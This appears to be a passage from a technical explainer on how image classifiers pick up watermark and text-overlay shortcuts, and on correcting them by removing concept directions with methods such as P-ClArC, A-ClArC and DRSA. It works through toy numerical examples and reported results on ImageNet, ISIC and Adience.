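| Overlay | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
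|---|---|---|---|
| "husky" on cats | 42 | 16 | 0 |
| "church" on goldfish | 24 | 12 | 0 |

Each class has 50 test pictures, so CLIP's classifier got 21 fewer cat pictures and 12 fewer goldfish pictures right. The researchers chose these two combinations because the overlay reduced accuracy a lot. Printing one of the ten class names on another class's pictures gives 90 possible combinations, and the typical loss is presumably smaller.

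How the classifiers were trained matters even more for interpreting the results. To make them more sensitive to watermarks, the researchers printed each class's name on its training pictures, such as "husky" on huskies and "church" on churches, which introduced the shortcut that the test then measured. A classifier on top of CLIP could learn that one arrangement of letters goes with huskies and another with cats, even if CLIP linked neither word to an animal. The losses show that CLIP's representation retains enough of the lettering to distinguish the words, but not that CLIP associates "husky" with a kind of dog. They also overstate the loss to expect from a classifier trained on ordinary pictures.

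The same training makes DINOv2's result more informative, because its classifier had the chance to learn the words, yet its accuracy did not fall when they were misleading. The SwordBench paper suggests that DINOv2 does not pick up on text because it learned only from pictures. DINOv2's representation may instead distinguish the words but separate the ten very different classes so well that the classifier did not need them. Training a classifier on that representation to name words printed on a plain background would help decide between these explanations. Fifty pictures are also too few to rule out a small effect. If the overlay caused errors on 6% of all cat pictures, a sample of 50 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty.

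The DINOv2 result makes it unlikely that the overlay simply hid the animals. The comparison is imperfect because the CLIP model was larger than the other two and all three were trained on different images.

### Steering the representation

Steering changes a model's representation while it processes a picture, without retraining the model. *SwordBench* estimates a concept direction $v$ of length 1 for the watermark and subtracts the part of the representation $h$ that lies along it:

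$$\bar h=h-(v^\top h)\,v$$

The researchers compared many ways to estimate $v$, mostly from 500 pairs of pictures with and without the overlay. They measured the share of the accuracy loss that remains after steering. If accuracy is 100% on clean cats, 58% with the overlay and 79% after steering, half of the loss remains. A value above 100% means steering lowered accuracy further. The table shows this share, as a percentage, for directions estimated on pictures from all ten classes.

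| Method | CLIP, "husky" on cats | CLIP, "church" on goldfish | SigLIP, "husky" on cats | SigLIP, "church" on goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main direction of the paired differences (LAT) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| Difference between the averages | 40 | 17 | 11 | 19 |
| Linear support vector machine | 83 | 43 | 39 | 69 |
| Main direction of variation (PCA) | 18 | 13 | 360 | 260 |

LAT subtracts the representation of each clean picture from that of its watermarked copy and finds the direction these differences have most in common. It undid all of CLIP's loss and most of SigLIP's, but it needs both versions of the same picture. When the researchers put the overlay on different pictures from the clean ones, CLIP's loss on cats was 130% of what it had been without LAT. Someone who plants a watermark has both versions, but a photograph with a real source tag rarely comes with an untagged copy.

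The support vector machine was among the best methods for detecting the watermark but one of the weaker ones for removing it. Suppose the watermark shifts an image's representation by 3 along axis A and by 3 along axis B, and clean images vary little along A but a great deal along B. A good detector would rely almost entirely on A, where the shift stands out, so removing A would leave the whole shift along B in place.

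Steering restores accuracy whether the model reads the overlaid word or only matches its shape. But it could help show whether the representation contains a general trace of overlaid text or only a trace of one word. If a direction estimated only from "husky" overlays also restored accuracy on goldfish images with "church" printed on them, the trace would be general.

### How to tell reading from matching

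A model that reads the overlay, as meant here, should give an answer that matches what the word refers to. Accuracy alone cannot show this, because a misclassified cat counts as the same error whether the model answers "husky" or "pizza". *SwordBench* also uses only the names of its ten classes as overlays, with no nonsense words or other scripts. The table shows the expected results on cat pictures for a classifier trained, like those in *SwordBench*, with "husky" printed on its husky pictures.

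| Overlay | The model links words to things | The classifier matches lettering from training | The overlay only hides the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "husky" | More "husky" answers | More "husky" answers | Errors spread over the classes |
| "sled dog" | More "husky" answers | Little change | Errors spread over the classes |
| "ykhus", the same letters shuffled | Little change | Perhaps a few more "husky" answers | Errors spread over the classes |
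| "husky" in Chinese | More "husky" answers, if the captions included enough Chinese | Little change | Errors spread over the classes |

A synonym such as "sled dog" is the most useful control, because it means nearly the same as "husky" but is spelled quite differently. The word "husky" would also be informative if the classifier were trained only on clean pictures, because it could not have learned the word's shape from the overlays.

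Li and colleagues' ImageNet-W test is a partial control with another script. A CLIP model lost only 4.4 points to its Chinese characters, far less than the 42 points it lost with "husky" on cats. That gap would fit a model that responds to what English words refer to. But ImageNet-W covers 1,000 classes instead of one hand-picked combination, its characters name none of them, and nobody had trained a classifier on its watermarks beforehand. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

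## Removing the watermark signal inside the network

*SwordBench* used clean and marked copies of the same photographs, but photographs with real watermarks rarely have a clean copy. To remove a real watermark's signal, researchers therefore have to compare different photographs, some with the mark and some without. They estimate how the two groups differ inside the network, remove that difference, and measure how much of the mark's effect remains.

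### Fitting a direction to labelled photographs

Researchers first sort pictures into marked and unmarked ones, often with the help of heatmap clusters. They run each picture through the network up to a chosen layer and record its activations there as a list of numbers. The concept direction $v$ is a list with the same number of entries that describes how the activations of marked pictures differ from those of unmarked ones. Anders and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine to separate the two groups and used its weights, scaled to length 1, as $v$.

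The direction $v$ depends heavily on which pictures are compared. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the first rises with fine strokes while the second rises with cardboard texture. Cartons with the watermark average (3, 1), and cartons without it average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so $v$ = (1, 0), which reflects only strokes. Comparing the marked cartons instead with unmarked pictures from other classes, which average (1, −0.5) because they show little cardboard, gives a difference of (2, 1.5). Dividing by its length of 2.5 gives $v$ = (0.8, 0.6), which also includes a good deal of cardboard texture.

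Delzer and Bender therefore advise taking both groups from the same class, so that the features of the class itself appear equally in each. This works only if both groups represent the class well. Marked cartons come mainly from shopping sites, so they may have plainer backgrounds than unmarked cartons, and any such difference ends up in $v$.

A classifier's weights can point in the wrong direction even when the pictures are well chosen, which may be why the support vector machine's direction did worse than the difference between the averages in *SwordBench*. Suppose two unmarked cartons have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two marked ones have (3, 1) and (1, −1). The mark adds 2 to the first activation, while an unrelated feature such as brightness raises or lowers both activations together. The best separating weights are proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting the second activation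 cancels the brightness and leaves 0 for both unmarked pictures and 2 for both marked ones. But the mark shifts the activations by (2, 0), and deleting the (1, −1) direction turns that shift into (1, 1). Half of the shift stays in the first activation, and the mark now affects the second activation too.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proposes a pattern-based direction that avoids this problem. A classifier predicts the label from the activations. The pattern-based method does the reverse and predicts each activation from the label $t$, which is 1 for marked pictures and 0 for unmarked ones:

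$$v\propto\frac{\mathrm{cov}[A,t]}{\sigma_t^2}$$

$A$ denotes the activations and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance of the labels. With yes-or-no labels, the formula reduces to the difference between the two groups' average activations. In the example, this difference is (2, 0), which equals the mark's shift. The formula is also more robust to noise than classifier weights.

If $v$ has a separate weight for every cell of a feature map, it describes a mark in a particular place and may not match the same mark in another corner. Taking each map's maximum or average avoids this. Pahde and colleagues took the maximum when searching for marked pictures.

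### Adding the mark everywhere, or projecting it out

Anders and colleagues used such directions in two methods called Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the mark to pictures of other classes and continues training, so that the mark no longer helps to predict the original class. When the mark is a simple overlay, they can cut it from one photograph and blend it into others. When its shape differs in every picture, as with a mannequin's head, they instead add the direction $v$ to the activations and train only the layers after the one where they add it. If the earlier layers could change too, the network might encode the mark in a different direction.

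The projective version, P-ClArC, needs no further training. It inserts a step that gives every picture the same value along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ alone:

$$h(x)=(I-vv^\top)x+vv^\top z$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, $x$ is the picture's activations and $z$ is the average activations of the unmarked pictures. For example, with the direction $v$ = (0.8, 0.6) from above, suppose a marked carton has $x$ = (3, 1) and the unmarked cartons have $z$ = (1, 1). The carton's value along $v$ is 0.8 · 3 + 0.6 · 1 = 3, and the average's value is 0.8 · 1 + 0.6 · 1 = 1.4. The carton's value is 1.6 higher, so the method subtracts 1.6 · (0.8, 0.6) = (1.28, 0.96) from $x$, which gives (1.72, 0.04).

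Removing the correct direction, (1, 0), would have given (1, 1), the same as an average unmarked carton. Removing the tilted direction leaves too much of the stroke signal, 1.72 instead of 1, and also removes nearly all of the cardboard signal.

If the next step is a linear score with weights $w$, projecting out $v$ is equivalent to replacing $w$ once with $(I-vv^\top)w$ and adjusting the constant. The Fisher vector classifier ends in a linear step, so one could fit a direction $v$ to tagged and untagged horse pictures and correct the horse weights this way.

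### What the corrections did on ImageNet

Anders and colleagues first tested A-ClArC on handwritten digits, coloured as in their test of SpRAy. When they coloured every test picture, the worst network fell to about 10% accuracy. After further training with the colour spread over all ten digits, every network did almost as well on the fully coloured pictures as on the ordinary ones.

For ImageNet, they continued training VGG16 for 10 epochs on 100 classes, with the mark pasted into some of the pictures. A control network had the same extra training on unaltered pictures. They then tested both networks on the original validation pictures and on copies that all had the mark.

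On the copies with Chinese characters, the corrected network was clearly more accurate than the control. With jigsaw outlines, the control's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected network got about 50% right. The correction made little difference for the garbage truck watermark, the Alibaba mark and the rounded corners of the stole pictures, but these had barely reduced the original network's accuracy.

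The corrected networks lost no visible accuracy on the clean pictures. None of ImageNet's carton validation pictures has the Chinese characters, so removing that cue shouldn't cause new errors on them unless the correction damages something else.

The heatmaps are consistent with the accuracy figures. The corrected network assigned less relevance to the characters, mostly at their high-contrast right-hand end. The control assigned more relevance to the characters than before and less to the cartons, so extra training alone did not solve the problem. However, the researchers tested the corrected network with the same overlay they had used to correct it, and they did not report whether it had also become less sensitive to other Chinese text.

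They tested P-ClArC on other marks, including the mannequin heads that appear in many pictures of stoles. They measured its effect on each class's raw score, divided by the picture's largest absolute score. The table shows the averages at the fourth layer of VGG16's convolutional part.

| Pictures and network | Score of the correct class | Score of "stole" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures, original network | 0.91 | 0.11 |
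| Direction added to the activations, original network | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Direction added to the activations, corrected network | 0.87 | 0.11 |

On clean pictures, the averages for the original and corrected networks differed by no more than 0.03 at all three depths tested, both for this mark and for a computer-drawn laptop lid. Averaging over 100 classes could hide a loss in one of them. If the validation set has 50 pictures per class and the corrected network misclassified 25 more stole pictures than the original, its overall accuracy would drop by only half a percentage point.

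### Why adding the direction back is a weak test

The table looks like a clear success, but it would have looked much the same for a poorly chosen direction. If somebody adds any multiple $s$ of $v$ to a picture's activations, the projection removes it again:

$$h(x+sv)=h(x)$$

This is true for every direction of length 1, including a random one, so undoing the damage confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that $v$ describes mannequin heads.

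Anders and colleagues recognised this problem and ran further checks. In one, they tested whether adding $v$ raises the score of the class that has the mark. For "stole", the score rose from 0.11 to 0.53, so the direction contains something specific to that class.

Their experiment with skin photographs shows why the check is necessary. In the ISIC 2019 collection, coloured plasters appear next to harmless moles but not next to other kinds of skin lesion, including melanomas, so adding a direction for "plaster" should raise the probability of "harmless mole". At the tenth layer, it raised that probability from 0.51 to 0.94, while the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11. At the input pixels, it lowered the probability of "harmless mole" from 0.51 to 0.00, so that direction did not describe a feature of the class. P-ClArC still brought the probability of "harmless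 mole" back to 0.54 and raised that of the correct class from 0.38 to 0.83.

A direction for the stole itself would also raise the "stole" class, so the researchers also made heatmaps for the small classifier that defines $v$. These show which parts of a picture make the classifier count it as marked. For mannequin heads, the heatmaps highlighted both the head and the stole at the fourth layer, but almost only the head at the tenth.

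The test with coloured digits was again the most convincing, because the researchers added the colour to the pictures rather than to the activations. The corrected networks did better than the originals. Networks corrected with a random direction did considerably worse, so in this case the fitted direction had captured all or much of the colour.

### Splitting the carton score into four parts

All of these methods need someone to label the marked images first. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai and colleagues instead used relevance to find directions in the network's activations, then looked for the watermark among them.

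They started from LRP's relevance at an intermediate layer. If activation $a_j$ has relevance $R_j$, then $c_j=R_j/a_j$ is roughly how strongly the score responds to that activation. For a group of directions $U_k$, all at right angles to each other, the group's share of the score is

$$R_k=(U_k^\top a)^\top(U_k^\top c)$$

Suppose the activations are $a$ = (3, 1) and the responses are $c$ = (1, 2), so the score is 3 · 1 + 1 · 2 = 5. Along the direction (0.8, 0.6), the activations have a value of 3 and the responses a value of 2, so this direction's share of the score is 3 · 2 = 6. Along (−0.6, 0.8), the values are −1 and 1, so the share is −1. The shares still add up to 5, but now the first direction supports the class and the second opposes it.

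Many sets of directions would add up correctly, so the method, called disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), searches for a useful one. It favours groups of directions, or subspaces, that each have an especially high share of the relevance in some pictures, and a balance between the groups so that one does not take all the relevance. The researchers split VGG16's activations into four subspaces, which they fitted using training pictures of cartons.

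One of the four, S4, picked out the Chinese characters in pictures where they were easy to see. To measure how well it did this, the researchers labelled 100 other carton training pictures by hand and found the watermark in 42. S4's relevance was higher for a random marked picture than for a random unmarked one 90.9% of the time. Clustering whole heatmaps, as in SpRAy, reached 84.2% with its best cluster, although the researchers used a simpler clustering algorithm than SpRAy's. With only 100 pictures, the gap is only suggestive.

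They then corrected the carton score by subtracting S4's share. Since S4 also contained some other evidence, they subtracted only the part above its average over the carton training pictures:

$$f_{\text{refined}}(x)=f(x)-\max\bigl(0,\;R_{S4}(x)-\mathbb{E}[R_{S4}]\bigr)$$

If S4's average is 2, a crate picture with a pasted watermark and an S4 relevance of 5 loses 3 points from its carton score. A clean carton picture with an S4 relevance of 1 loses nothing.

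The test used images of cartons and of the four classes that VGG16 most often confused with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. The researchers pasted one of three watermarks taken from real carton photographs onto some of the non-carton images at 50% opacity.

| Non-carton pictures with a watermark | Original network | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 82% accuracy | As good as the original |
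| 25% | About 76% accuracy | 3.6 points higher |
| 50% | Many more pictures misclassified as cartons | A larger improvement than at 25% |

The five classes have 250 validation pictures between them, so at 25% the watermarks reduced the number of correct answers by about 15 and the correction recovered 9. Retraining the network's last layer on pictures with added watermarks recovered 12. Unlike the DRSA correction, retraining requires somebody to make the watermarked training pictures and choose how many to use.

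Pasting watermarks into pictures is a better test than adding a fitted direction to the activations, because the correction isn't guaranteed to remove the effect of a pasted mark. The test on clean pictures also had a fair chance of revealing side effects. But the correction changes only the carton score, so it could not fix an error in which the watermark made the classifier mistake a crate for a packet.

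### When the direction contains the wrong things

The toy carton network shows how misleading a bad direction can be. Suppose its carton score is twice the stroke activation plus the cardboard activation. The table compares the scores after removing the tilted direction and after removing the correct one, again with $z$ = (1, 1).

| Picture | Activations | Original score | After removing (0.8, 0.6) | After removing (1, 0) |
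|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked carton | (3, 1) | 7 | 3.48 | 3 |
| Unmarked carton | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unmarked carton with more visible cardboard | (1, 2) | 4 | 2.68 | 4 |

With the tilted direction, the mark's effect drops from 4 points to 0.48, but the picture with the most cardboard now has the lowest carton score, which the top two rows don't show. To avoid this problem, the mark's direction must be nearly at right angles to the directions of the proper features. Delzer and Bender point out that this may not hold in practice, especially with small collections of pictures.

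In the stole class, rounded corners appear only in pictures of one particular blue stole. When Anders and colleagues removed a direction that people had labeled "rounded corners" at the fourth layer, the corners lost relevance. When they removed a direction with the same label at the tenth layer, the blue stole lost relevance and the corners gained some.

The opposite failure occurred with ocarinas, small wind instruments. Many ocarina pictures contain a colourful pattern, and A-ClArC did not reduce the relevance of the whole pattern. The researchers suggest that the pattern varied too much between pictures or that the examples did not describe it precisely enough.

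A direction fitted on one class can also fail on another. In the Adience collection of faces, men often wear shirt collars and women rarely do, and a network that predicted gender used collars as evidence for "male". Anders and colleagues fitted a collar direction on pictures of men. For men, P-ClArC reduced the relevance of collars, but also that of uncovered ears, which often appear in the same pictures. For women, the direction sometimes responded to long hair or a pearl necklace as if it were a collar, and P-ClArC did not reliably reduce the relevance of real collars.

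The effect on accuracy was mixed. At the tenth layer, the correction fixed 3.1% of the errors on women but introduced errors on 0.9% of the women the network had classified correctly. The network was 94% accurate overall. If it was equally accurate on women, the correction would fix about 2 errors and introduce about 8 in every 1,000 pictures of women. For men, it fixed 8.4% of the errors and turned 0.4% of the correct answers into errors, a gain of about 1 picture in 1,000 under the same assumption.

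A loss of that kind is not always a fault. If the network had recognised some men only by their collars, those correct answers should disappear. Anders and colleagues note that P-ClArC cannot improve a network's ability to generalise, because the remaining weights never adapt. They see it mainly as a way to estimate more fairly how well the network performs without the cue. But a drop in accuracy looks the same whether the correction removed a bad cue or a good one, so somebody still has to inspect the pictures whose answers changed.

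### Later corrections

Newer methods try to limit these side effects. Right Reason ClArC adds a penalty during further training. It starts from the network's sensitivity to the direction,

$$S=\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v$$

which measures how much the score $f$ would change if the activations $a$ moved slightly along $v$. The penalty pushes $S$ towards zero, while the ordinary training objective keeps the answers correct. Delzer and Bender write that this generally works better than the original two methods.

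The sensitivity still depends on the direction $v$. In the toy network, the weights are (2, 1), so the sensitivity to the correct direction is 2, and it becomes zero when the stroke weight is zero. With the tilted direction (0.8, 0.6), the weights (−0.75, 1) also give a sensitivity of zero, since −0.75 · 0.8 + 1 · 0.6 = 0. But in a network with those weights, a watermark would lower the carton score.

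Reactive ClArC, a 2024 variant, applies the projection only under certain conditions, such as when the activations indicate a mark or the network has predicted the affected class. In the toy example, the values along (0.8, 0.6) are 3 for the marked carton, 1.4 for the ordinary unmarked one and 2 for the one with more cardboard. A threshold of 2.5 would correct only the marked carton and leave the other two scores at 3 and 4. The marked carton would still lose most of its cardboard evidence, so the condition protects only the unmarked pictures. DRSA's subtraction of excess relevance works on a similar principle.

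In their 2026 comparison, Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC and Right Reason ClArC against methods that don't use explanations, with little training data and a very strong misleading cue. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It makes the smallest change to a picture that would flip the network's answer, then adds the changed pictures to the training data so that the misleading cue no longer predicts the label. Unlike the ClArC methods, it doesn't fit a direction inside the network.

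All the methods in the comparison except distillation need labels, either from a person or from SpRAy, which has trouble with very small groups. Choosing settings, such as the layer for the projection, also requires the rare pictures that break the link between cue and class. If a validation set contains only three unmarked pictures of the affected class, one changed prediction moves the accuracy on them by 33 percentage points, and the choice of layer becomes largely luck.

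### Deletion as a test of the name

Removing a direction also tests whether people have named the cue correctly. Somebody labels pictures as "watermarked" or "not watermarked", fits a direction to those labels and deletes it. They then paste a watermark into clean pictures and measure how much of its original effect remains:

$$r=\frac{f'(x_{\text{marked}})-f'(x)}{f(x_{\text{marked}})-f(x)}$$

Here $f$ is the original score, $f'$ is the corrected one, and $x$ is the picture without the mark. For the toy carton and the tilted direction, $r$ = 0.48/4, or 12%. If $r$ is well above zero, the labelled property, at least as the direction represents it, did not account for the whole cue.

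The DRSA experiment comes closest to this test, although it measured accuracy instead of scores. After the researchers subtracted the excess relevance of the "watermark" subspace, pasted watermarks still led to the loss of about 6 of the 15 correct answers. One possible reason is that the subtraction leaves S4's average in place. In a sample of carton training pictures, 42% had the watermark, so that average probably includes some of the watermark's effect. The characters may also add to the carton score through the other three subspaces, for instance if their strokes resemble the printing on a box. Some pictures may also have become harder to recognise because a line of text covered part of the object.

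Two simple controls could separate these explanations. Subtracting all of S4's relevance would show whether the average was responsible, though it would also remove some good evidence. Covering the same strip with a plain translucent band would show how many answers disappear because the object is partly hidden. If pasted characters still raised the carton score after both controls, the network would be using features outside the subspace called "watermark" to connect the characters with "carton".

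A value of $r$ near zero would not confirm the name "watermark" either, because the deleted direction may be broader than its label. A test could fit the direction on Chinese watermarks and then paste in invented characters, a stretch of wire fence, or the same Chinese text at a different size. If deletion also cancelled the effect of the fence, "dense strokes" would be a better name for the cue. If it cancelled only the effect of the original text, "watermark" would be too general.

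Labels can also fail to capture the cue a network uses. Delzer and Bender trained a network to distinguish smiling from unsmiling faces and put a watermark in the bottom right corner of every picture, usually bolder on the smiling faces. The heatmaps showed that the network used the watermark, in some cases ignoring the mouth entirely. Sorting these pictures by whether they had a watermark would have put them all in one group, leaving no second group from which to fit a direction. The useful labels were "bold" and "faint", because the network was responding to the watermark's opacity.
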